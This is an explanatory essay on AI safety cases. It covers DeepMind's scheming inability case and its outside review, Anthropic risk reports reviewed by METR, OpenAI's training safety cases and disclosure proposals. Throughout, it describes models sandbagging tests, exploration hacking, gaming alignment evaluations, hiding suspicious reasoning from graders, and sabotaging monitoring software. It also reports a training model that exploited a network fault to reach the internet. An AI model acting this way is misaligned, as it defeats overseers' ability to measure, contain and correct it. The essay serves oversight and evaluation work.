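The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The case therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. Their suggestions include using ARC's heuristic explanations and training Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's rewards don't fall much, Alice probably wasn't holding back.

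The second claim assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The sketch makes this assumption easier to satisfy by excluding questions that involve value judgements. By 2025, experiments had shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, but had not shown the same benefit when this gap was small or absent. This matters because a judge may have all the relevant information about a piece of AI research and still be unable to evaluate it.

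The fourth claim depends on where the company uses the agent. In the sketch, one copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each period of work, perhaps 12 hours. An error rate of 1% over 1,000 tasks would mean about ten bad results. That might be acceptable if each wasted a week of work, but not if a single one could cause a catastrophe, because a limit on how often the agent errs doesn't stop it from saving its errors for the tasks where they would do the most harm.

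Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. They suggest combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that the case doesn't depend entirely on one set of assumptions.

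## Published safety cases examined from outside

Debate training and heuristic estimators are still research projects, but AI companies already have to decide which models to use and release. Since 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed arguments that particular models pose little risk, and outside reviewers have examined those arguments. Much of the disagreement has been about what the developers assumed when interpreting their results.

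### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They didn't try to show that the model had good goals. They argued that it was too limited to cause severe harm inside the company even if its goals were bad. This is an inability argument with two premises:

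1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can put to use.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first premise is background evidence, which DeepMind supported with published papers and its own analysis of threats. The second came from sixteen tests. Five measured stealth, including whether the model could conceal what it had done, get past a monitor, or influence a person's decision unnoticed. The other eleven measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model would notice and act on facts about its own setup. DeepMind concluded that the model was less stealthy than people and failed the awareness tests.

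The first premise determines how much these results support the safety case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has top human-level stealth and an independent 20% chance that it has situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, the tests leave a 1% chance that the model has them. If either ability alone is enough, they leave a 24% chance that it has at least one. If severe harm requires neither, the tests are irrelevant.

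Assuming that stealth and situational awareness are independent also probably understates the chance that a model has both, because a more capable model is likely to be better at each. If every model with top-level stealth also had situational awareness, the chance of having both would be 5%.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how six outsiders assessed the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. The team included Robin Bloomfield, who developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby, and some people who had never worked on a safety case.

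The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and brainstormed ways an AI inside Google could cause severe harm. They also read the works DeepMind cited, graded the test evidence, and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. The reviewers, between them, had already noticed many of the problems on first reading.

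DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had little other contact with the company, so they spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind might already have had.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, releasing its tests and listing many of its own doubts. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. The model's official documentation cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which are harsh for a research paper. They said the gaps they found are typical of the field.

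Some of the gaps were in the claim itself. DeepMind's diagram says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the paper's summary says "almost certainly incapable" and most of the text covers only scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broad wording makes the assumption about oversight even more important.

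DeepMind also didn't define severe harm in the paper. In other work, it had said that society should decide which harms count as severe. That position is reasonable, but a reviewer can't check a claim about an undefined harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Outside reviewers also couldn't tell who would use the model. DeepMind described an "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and control over Android, Chrome and Search. A safety case for a model that edits Android's code needs very different evidence from one for a model that drafts research notes, even if both models get the same test scores.

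### The sources cited as expert consensus

DeepMind claimed that severe harm requires situational awareness. It described its support for this claim as expert consensus and cited two works. One, a 2022 report by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes how a model could learn to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its training and deployment. The reviewers thought this report supported the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but did not support any particular minimum level.

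The other was a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. They also argue that situational awareness helps a model deceive people, but they describe failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score its behaviour. DeepMind cited the paper for the first point but left out the second.

This omission matters a lot for the broad claim that the model couldn't cause severe harm, but less for the narrow claim about scheming, since a model can exploit a scoring flaw without any secret plan. Even if both works had fully supported DeepMind's premise, two works wouldn't establish a consensus.

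DeepMind cited three more papers when discussing how much awareness a model would need. Two mainly measure situational awareness, and the third connects a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge. The reviewers concluded that none of the three shows at what level of awareness a model becomes dangerous. Together, the sources support the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

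Finding this problem required reading the cited papers to see what DeepMind had left out. A reviewer could have missed it even with every test log from DeepMind.

### Can ordinary oversight prevent severe harm?

DeepMind based the requirement for top human-level stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

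DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison. They called it an intuitive analogy that depends on three unproven assumptions:

- Ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by employees.
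- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees.
- AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

The last two raise a reference class problem, because DeepMind used the record of human employees to predict what AI agents can do. DeepMind listed several reasons to doubt that the record applies. For example, AI agents can act faster than people can check, get more opportunities to cause harm, and may write code that human reviewers don't understand. Companies also have financial reasons to check AI-generated work less carefully. DeepMind still expected its argument to hold for the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

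The reviewers challenged the first assumption with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused great damage without being unusually good at deception.

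Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it illustrates the problem but isn't strictly a counterexample. CrowdStrike's loss is large enough to be one. DeepMind could object that the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, while a scheming model would have to hide its intentions. But a saboteur needs to get only one harmful change approved, and a change that looks like an honest mistake could pass the same checks as an actual mistake. Investigators might identify the culprit afterwards, but that wouldn't undo the harm.

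The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised bets a trader had hidden. They give it much less attention than the two accidents, though it seems a better comparison because the trader was deliberately evading oversight.

These cases show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, though such harm may still be rare. A rate low enough for employees may be too high for AI agents, because agents can do much more work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in a million changes to important systems gets past the usual checks and causes severe harm. A company whose staff make 100,000 such changes a year would expect severe harm once a decade. If its AI agents made 10 million changes a year under the same checks, it would expect severe harm ten times a year.

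### Harm without stealth or awareness

The reviewers also looked for ways a model could cause severe harm with less stealth or awareness than DeepMind assumed. A company can supply much of the awareness by giving the model internal documents, a memory of earlier sessions, or access to tools. The software that runs the model can let it combine many harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence, so that no single step triggers an alarm.

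In one of their scenarios, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service. Its summary is plausible, the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When demand rises, the service fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. This can happen without the model being stealthy, situationally aware or misaligned.

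In another scenario, engineers start by giving AI routine work, see that it does well, and gradually check it less. Eventually it writes most of the code, and nobody understands the system well enough to notice when something goes wrong. A model might also weaken the monitoring software it works on, and a more capable successor could later exploit that weakness. A safety case that relies on this software then depends on something the AI helped to build.

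The reviewers rated the coding accident as moderately plausible without further safeguards, and the plausibility of deliberate sabotage of the safety systems as low to moderate but rising. These ratings come from group discussion, not incident rates, so they are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. But the scenarios only need to be credible to show that DeepMind hadn't established its first premise.

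Oversight might still be good enough to stop all of this. To argue that, DeepMind would have to describe who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, and how well they perform under pressure. Its argument would then depend more on its controls working and less on the model being incapable.

### How strongly the tests supported the claims

Two reviewers used the idea behind the likelihood ratio to grade the test evidence on a five-point scale from strong support to evidence against the claim.

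| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak support |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate support |
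| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak support |

The support was moderate for claims about the tests and weak for claims about what the model could do in use. Poor performance could mean that the model lacked the ability being tested, planned badly or struggled with the tools. The tests also mainly examined the language model alone, which was one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram of how a company would use it. The others included memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers.

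The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. A third depended heavily on long-term planning, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to stealth. The reviewers were inconsistent about the remaining two, treating them as nearly neutral in one place and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. In one of those two tests, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This result is not reassuring, though it may reflect persuasion and hurried users more than stealth.

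Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that a setting was preventing it from finishing its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If tests are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, three give a combined ratio of 8, while eleven give 2,048.

The benchmarks for success also had weaknesses. DeepMind acknowledged that it had few human results for comparison and that they varied a lot. It also called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

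Another problem with tests of stealth is that a sufficiently stealthy model could fail them on purpose. DeepMind listed such sandbagging among its doubts, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out. DeepMind's conclusion that the model wasn't good at hiding things therefore depended on assuming that it wasn't hiding its abilities. Other evidence, such as studies of the model's internal activity, might avoid this circularity.

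The reviewers also point out that engineers usually want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm. Nobody could show this through testing alone, because with the uniform prior used earlier, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion runs without a failure. Holding an AI model to this standard would rule out almost any deployment that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind might reasonably dispute the standard, but it would then need to propose another.

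The two reviewers who did the grading found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they said the grades themselves were "not directly useful". Their verdict carries some weight because Bloomfield helped to develop the method. They didn't publish numerical estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The team learned more about whether DeepMind's argument was sound by reading the citations and looking for counterexamples.

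The team didn't estimate overall confidence in the top claim because too many doubts about the logic were unresolved. This follows Assurance 2.0, which recommends resolving such doubts before estimating confidence.

DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months, so it doesn't cover the company's 2026 models. The four-month limit was informal, and DeepMind specified no measurable change that would end it sooner. The argument also depended on the models lacking situational awareness and planning abilities, which DeepMind had commercial reasons to develop because they make AI agents more useful.

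The reviewers don't report any reply from DeepMind to these criticisms. Publishing the argument at least allowed outsiders to find its flaws. Companies that publish less get less detailed criticism, and that shouldn't count in their favour.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". The report was practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic published it alongside an internal review and a review by the outside evaluator METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its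 conclusion to some future models, within limits it specified.

In 2026, Anthropic made these reports a regular part of its safety policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now publishes one every three to six months and compares new models with the previous report at release. The policy calls for a strong argument that risks are under control, but requires external review only in certain circumstances. thezvi objects that a company can always persuade itself with its own safety case if the stakes are high enough. Outside review is the obvious remedy, but it can't prevent a bad release if it comes months afterward.

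METR has disagreed with Anthropic several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem if there was one, given that models can recognise tests. This probability determines the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and Anthropic and METR could disagree about it even if both accepted every test result.

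METR (2026) also drew on evidence that ordinary readers lacked. Anthropic gave METR five passages that the public version left out and answered its questions. METR added its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and early results from tests it hadn't released. So a well-informed reviewer at METR would have had different background evidence from a well-informed reviewer elsewhere.

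Anthropic revised its report in response to the criticism, and METR reviewed the new version. The same happened with a February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

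### Agreement for a different reason

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the models the company had by 15 July. The company raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still support very low. It also disclosed several of its own mistakes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these included training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and leaving agents unmonitored and unrestricted while they had access to sensitive resources.

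Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

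METR and Anthropic therefore had similar confidence in the top claim but disagreed about how well the report supported it. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the rating could easily miss the disagreement. The agreement also depends on the current limits of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's business is to make them more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. It contained examples, withheld from the public, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public and METR were therefore judging the same claim with different background evidence, and they should not be equally confident in it.

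Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose sabotage can cause a catastrophe only if the model is capable of it and monitoring fails to stop it. To be cautious, we ignore the chance that a capable model would behave well. Suppose also that readers of the public report think monitoring would work 80% of the time, while readers of the full report think 50%.

| Chance that the model is incapable of serious sabotage | Confidence from public evidence | Confidence from full evidence |
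|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 95% |
| 40% | 88% | 70% |

The withheld examples lower confidence by three percentage points for the weaker model and by 18 for the stronger one. Both groups might reasonably call the weaker model's risk low, but a reader who takes that agreement as proof that the monitoring is good will be badly wrong about the next model.

Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may understand its oversight of them better than its researchers realise. If they do, they may be better at exploiting gaps, so the example's 50% monitoring figure would be too high for a more capable model. The table keeps that figure fixed, so it probably understates the problem.

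Readers who trust METR know from its review that the withheld examples make the monitoring look worse, so they should lower their confidence even without seeing the examples. But they can't tell how far to lower it, because METR didn't publish the examples or give probabilities from before and after it saw them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because they rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a fair criticism of a one-word risk rating such as "low". It is harder to apply to details of how monitoring fails, because a model or an attacker could use them. A trusted reviewer with full access may be the best available substitute for publishing those details.

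### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

A reviewer's access helps the public only if the reviewer can report unwelcome findings. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions.

A company with a right of veto could still allow only favorable reviews to be published. METR's published criticisms suggest that Anthropic doesn't do this, although outsiders wouldn't necessarily learn of a review it had blocked.

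Anthropic agreed to better terms for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any important finding depended on the missing material, so readers would at least know where the gaps were. METR also had much more evidence than before, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

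METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic and METR could agree about the danger from existing models while disagreeing about how close the company was to a more dangerous stage.

METR also published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data, which Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Members of the team disagreed about some of this, and Anthropic's redactions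 prevented them from publishing more detailed estimates.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

How fast the software and prompts around a model improve is background evidence for any safety case that has to last. Buhl and colleagues suggested allowing for a year of expected improvements. If those improvements came twice as fast as the developer expected, the allowance would last only six months and the safety case would expire early, even though its test scores were still accurate.

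### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety arguments earlier in development. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

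OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. This partly answers the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases tend to assess models after they are finished. OpenAI had just discovered that a model can also cause harm before its training is finished.

In November, OpenAI described its practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised them in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. According to its account, OpenAI's safety case process requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases but expects to proceed with more confidence as a result.

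IT之家 also reports that on 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published its guidelines, a research model still in training exploited a network configuration mistake and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It had already concluded, after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain capable models.

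A safety case for that training run could easily have assumed that the network was isolated. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, for example, include a datacentre with no outside connection in their sketch of a safety case based on debate. Isolation is a sensible safeguard, but a capable model may find faults that the network's designers missed. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the network is sealed, preferably from people or AI systems that have tried to break out.

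OpenAI has since added several layers of isolation and a system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The 35-second figure is useful for a safety case, but it covers only the last step. A person or an automatic monitor must first notice the problem and give the order. If that takes six hours, reducing the last step from ten minutes to 35 seconds makes little difference.

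The background changes again when OpenAI's staff start using a model. They can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A safety case for training in a sandbox would therefore not cover internal use of the same model.

These documents describe a process and its safeguards, but a reviewer would also need the argument that these make a particular model safe enough. OpenAI has at least arranged for outsiders to examine parts of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. DeepMind tried to answer similar questions about Gemini, but Apollo will have access to training data, flagged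 behaviour and records of past interventions.

### When training teaches the test

Outside critics also doubt whether good results on alignment tests show that a model is aligned. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests, and links to a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A model can game a test it doesn't recognise, because it may have learned the right responses to that kind of situation without learning to behave well elsewhere.

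In the earlier example, where unsafe models passed a test 30% of the time, a pass raised confidence in safety from 80% to 93%. If developers train on similar tasks until unsafe models pass 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence only from 80% to 81%. The training improves the score but makes it much weaker evidence of safety.

A developer therefore needs to disclose how it trained the model as well as how it tested it. The practices that thezvi lists from Anthropic's August report include exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from the grading process. If graders can penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. A reviewer who didn't know about this training would then give too much weight to written reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

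OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. In December 2026 it said that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can adjust their answers to score better, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*). It considers the combination of fixed tests, live observation and AI auditors more convincing than any one of them. Combining them should help, as long as the developer doesn't train the model on everything the auditors find and then use the same auditors to check the result.

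An outsider can't detect that kind of overlap from the scores. According to ITPro, OpenAI will give its assessors access to training and evaluation data where their work requires it, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. With both sets of data, an assessor can check how closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks, and set aside new tasks that the model has not been trained on.

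## What a developer should state

Outside reviewers spend much of their time working out assumptions that developers haven't written down. To fix this, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring any developer that argues from test results to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Independent experts would then review the justifications.

Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: the developer has considered every relevant threat, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and the testers drew out everything the model can do. Forecasts about future models need seven assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop training. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three testing assumptions when the danger is misuse by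 people, because testers can learn what human attackers know. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which may find methods that no person has thought of.

Under their proposal, regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. They think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule would probably stop a lot of frontier development. Someone who objects to that result can still support the disclosure, because a board needs to know about weak assumptions whatever the penalty.

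A developer should state which step of the argument each assumption supports and how much it matters, because a list of assumptions alone doesn't show this. The ten items below cover both. Most come from published proposals. Those marked as inferences follow from the calculations in earlier sections, and none of the proposals or laws discussed here includes them in the same form.

### Items 1 and 2: the claim and the system

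A developer should first state the claim, including the setting and period it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends that developers name the decision the case supports, and say whether they intend it to justify deployment or to serve as research. Without this information, a reviewer doesn't know how strict to be.

The setting matters because a safety claim can depend on conditions that may not hold when someone else deploys the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that a customer would gain little from reusing DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was partly because the argument relied on oversight inside Google, and a customer gets the model without Google's staff and monitoring. An argument that a model is safe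 whoever uses it, because it lacks a dangerous ability, would avoid this problem, but they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. They want developers to supply each model with a list of the conditions under which the safety claim holds, as makers of safety-rated components for cars and railways already do.

Item 2 is the exact system tested, the exact system deployed, and every difference between them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would say whether they had tested an early version, the launch version, a version with weakened refusals, or the finished product. In the paper's made-up example, researchers test a launch candidate with its safeguards off and without the software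 that would let it act as an agent. Turning off the safeguards makes the test more cautious, but leaving out the software makes it less cautious. A reader who sees only the score can't tell that either choice affected it.

Developers update models between major releases, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. DeepMind's external reviewers cite the CrowdStrike failure, where earlier checks on the company's product didn't prevent the damage from a later update. They ask for the model and monitor versions, prompts and tools used in each test.

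### Items 3 and 4: background sources and earlier data

Item 3 is a list of background sources, each next to the step of the argument it supports. For each source, the developer should state what the source found and what finding the step requires. This would have shown the difference between the findings on situational awareness in the papers DeepMind cited and the findings its argument required.

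The list should also say what kind of evidence each source provides. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide evidence into seven families:

- tests and user studies
- comparisons with people or other systems
- quantitative risk models
- expert judgement
- formal proofs
- records from real use
- studies of a model's internal workings

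The quality of evidence can be judged by five criteria: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. A review of 112 studies found that authors stated such criteria inconsistently. The criteria suit background evidence well because a source can do well on most of them and still fail on one that matters. For example, a record of cyberattacks could be complete but outdated.

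Counting families of evidence is a poor way to measure diversity. An expert's estimate and a risk model count as two families, but they provide little separate support if both rely on the same test results. The developer should therefore note where sources share data or authors.

Lee and colleagues also found that many studies call a system "no worse than" another without saying whether anyone has shown the other to be safe. A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor needs to say what evidence supported the predecessor's safety claim.

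Item 4 is the weight the developer gives to data from earlier systems, and why. This item is an inference. The weight can decide the result, as the earlier calculations showed, and reporting only the final figure hides that choice. The developer should name the earlier systems it counted and those it left out, explain why their records were clean, and say whether it included the data in the prior or treated them as separate evidence.

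### Items 5 and 6: tests and contrary evidence

Item 5 is the selection rule and a list of every test the developer ran. DeepMind's external reviewers ask for the complete design of each evaluation the case relies on, including how the developer chose the pass mark. The list should also include discarded runs and tests left out of the argument, since one pass picked from ten tests is nearly worthless as evidence. Preregistration and run logs can make the list credible. The developer should also say how closely the tests resemble the training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that, according to a 2025 transparency index, no major developer disclosed this adequately.

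Developers also select background evidence, so we infer that the rule should cover their literature search. A developer should say where and when it searched, and why it excluded relevant work. Lee and colleagues do this for their own review. They explain that they added seven papers by hand to the 112 from their systematic search, because some used older terminology and others were missing from the databases. Such an explanation takes a paragraph and lets a critic repeat the search and look for what it missed.

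Item 6 is contrary evidence. The 2007 issue of Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 uses the term "counter-evidence" for anything that could undermine a previously accepted argument. It calls for a search for such evidence throughout a system's life, and for the safety case to document the search method and the response to any evidence found. Some AI researchers read the 1997 version of the standard as letting a developer stop testing once it had one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues dispute that reading and say that engineers keep evaluating a safety-critical system until it leaves service.

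An AI developer should list failures, near misses, unresolved defeaters and published findings that count against its safety case. It should also state how thoroughly it searched for them and who did the searching. "None found" is considerably stronger evidence after a month's search by people assigned to find flaws in the argument than after an afternoon's search by the team that built the model.

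### Items 7 and 8: when the case fails and how firm it is

Item 7 lists the conditions that would void the case. DeepMind's external reviewers want measurable limits tied to the model version, the setting and the model's capabilities, and monitoring that would detect when the model crosses one. These limits matter most when the case relies on the model lacking an ability that the company is trying to build.

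A useful condition specifies a measurement, a limit, who monitors it, and what happens if the limit is passed. "The case lapses if capabilities improve substantially" specifies none of these. A better version would require staff to withdraw access within a day if the model completes more than 10% of a named set of tasks. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release, so with most safety cases, developers would have no way to tell that the case had lapsed.

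Item 8 is the developer's confidence under alternative backgrounds. The reviewers ask the developer to state its confidence in the top claim, or at least to identify the parts of the case it considers weakest. The recommendation to report several figures, one for each background, is inferred from the earlier sensitivity analysis. A reader who disagrees with the developer about managers or attackers can then find the figure that matches their view.

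The developer chooses which alternatives to show, and could choose only mild ones. At least one should therefore come from an outside critic.

### Items 9 and 10: restricted evidence and dates

Item 9 is evidence that the public can't see. The reviewers say a developer should disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted outsiders examine it where possible.

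Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and limit what a developer can claim when others can't check the evidence. They propose three levels:

- If the developer publishes enough for others to rerun the evaluation, the claim gets full empirical support.
- If publication would be dangerous but qualified reviewers can examine the material confidentially, the claim gets strong but qualified support.
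- If even confidential review is impossible, the claim can appear only as context. It can't justify a release or show that a model is below a danger threshold.

In the example of the third level, a developer may report that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents, but it can't use this as a reason to release the model.

Evidence about the most dangerous abilities is usually the hardest to share, so the rule limits claims about those abilities the most. That is reasonable, because false reassurance about them would do the most damage. But narrowing a claim doesn't make a model safer. Although a conference can control what a paper says, a company can drop the claim and release the model anyway. The rule therefore affects releases only if a board or regulator refuses to approve them without the stronger claim. It should apply only to claims that a model is safe, because a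 finding that a model is dangerous deserves a response even if it is secret.

Item 10 is the date when the developer stopped collecting background evidence, and its plan for updates. Updating is a common requirement, but asking for a cut-off date is an inference. A developer's statement about attackers can go out of date even while its test scores still describe the model accurately, so a reader in December needs to know whether the statement describes November or the previous winter. The developer should also list any evidence it knew about at the cut-off but hadn't yet assessed.

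### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a document like this. It is voluntary, and according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

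The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it agree to gather background evidence about each such risk, which the Chapter calls "model-independent information". This includes published research, records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. For each model, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which gives the regulator some protection against hand-picked examples.

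The Code gives weaker guidance on how much evidence from earlier models should count. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a company can avoid independent outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison covers benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture. Neither shows why the earlier model behaved well, and even closely related versions such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 can behave very differently in tests.

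California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less detail, and a developer could comply without explaining how its evidence supports its conclusion. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

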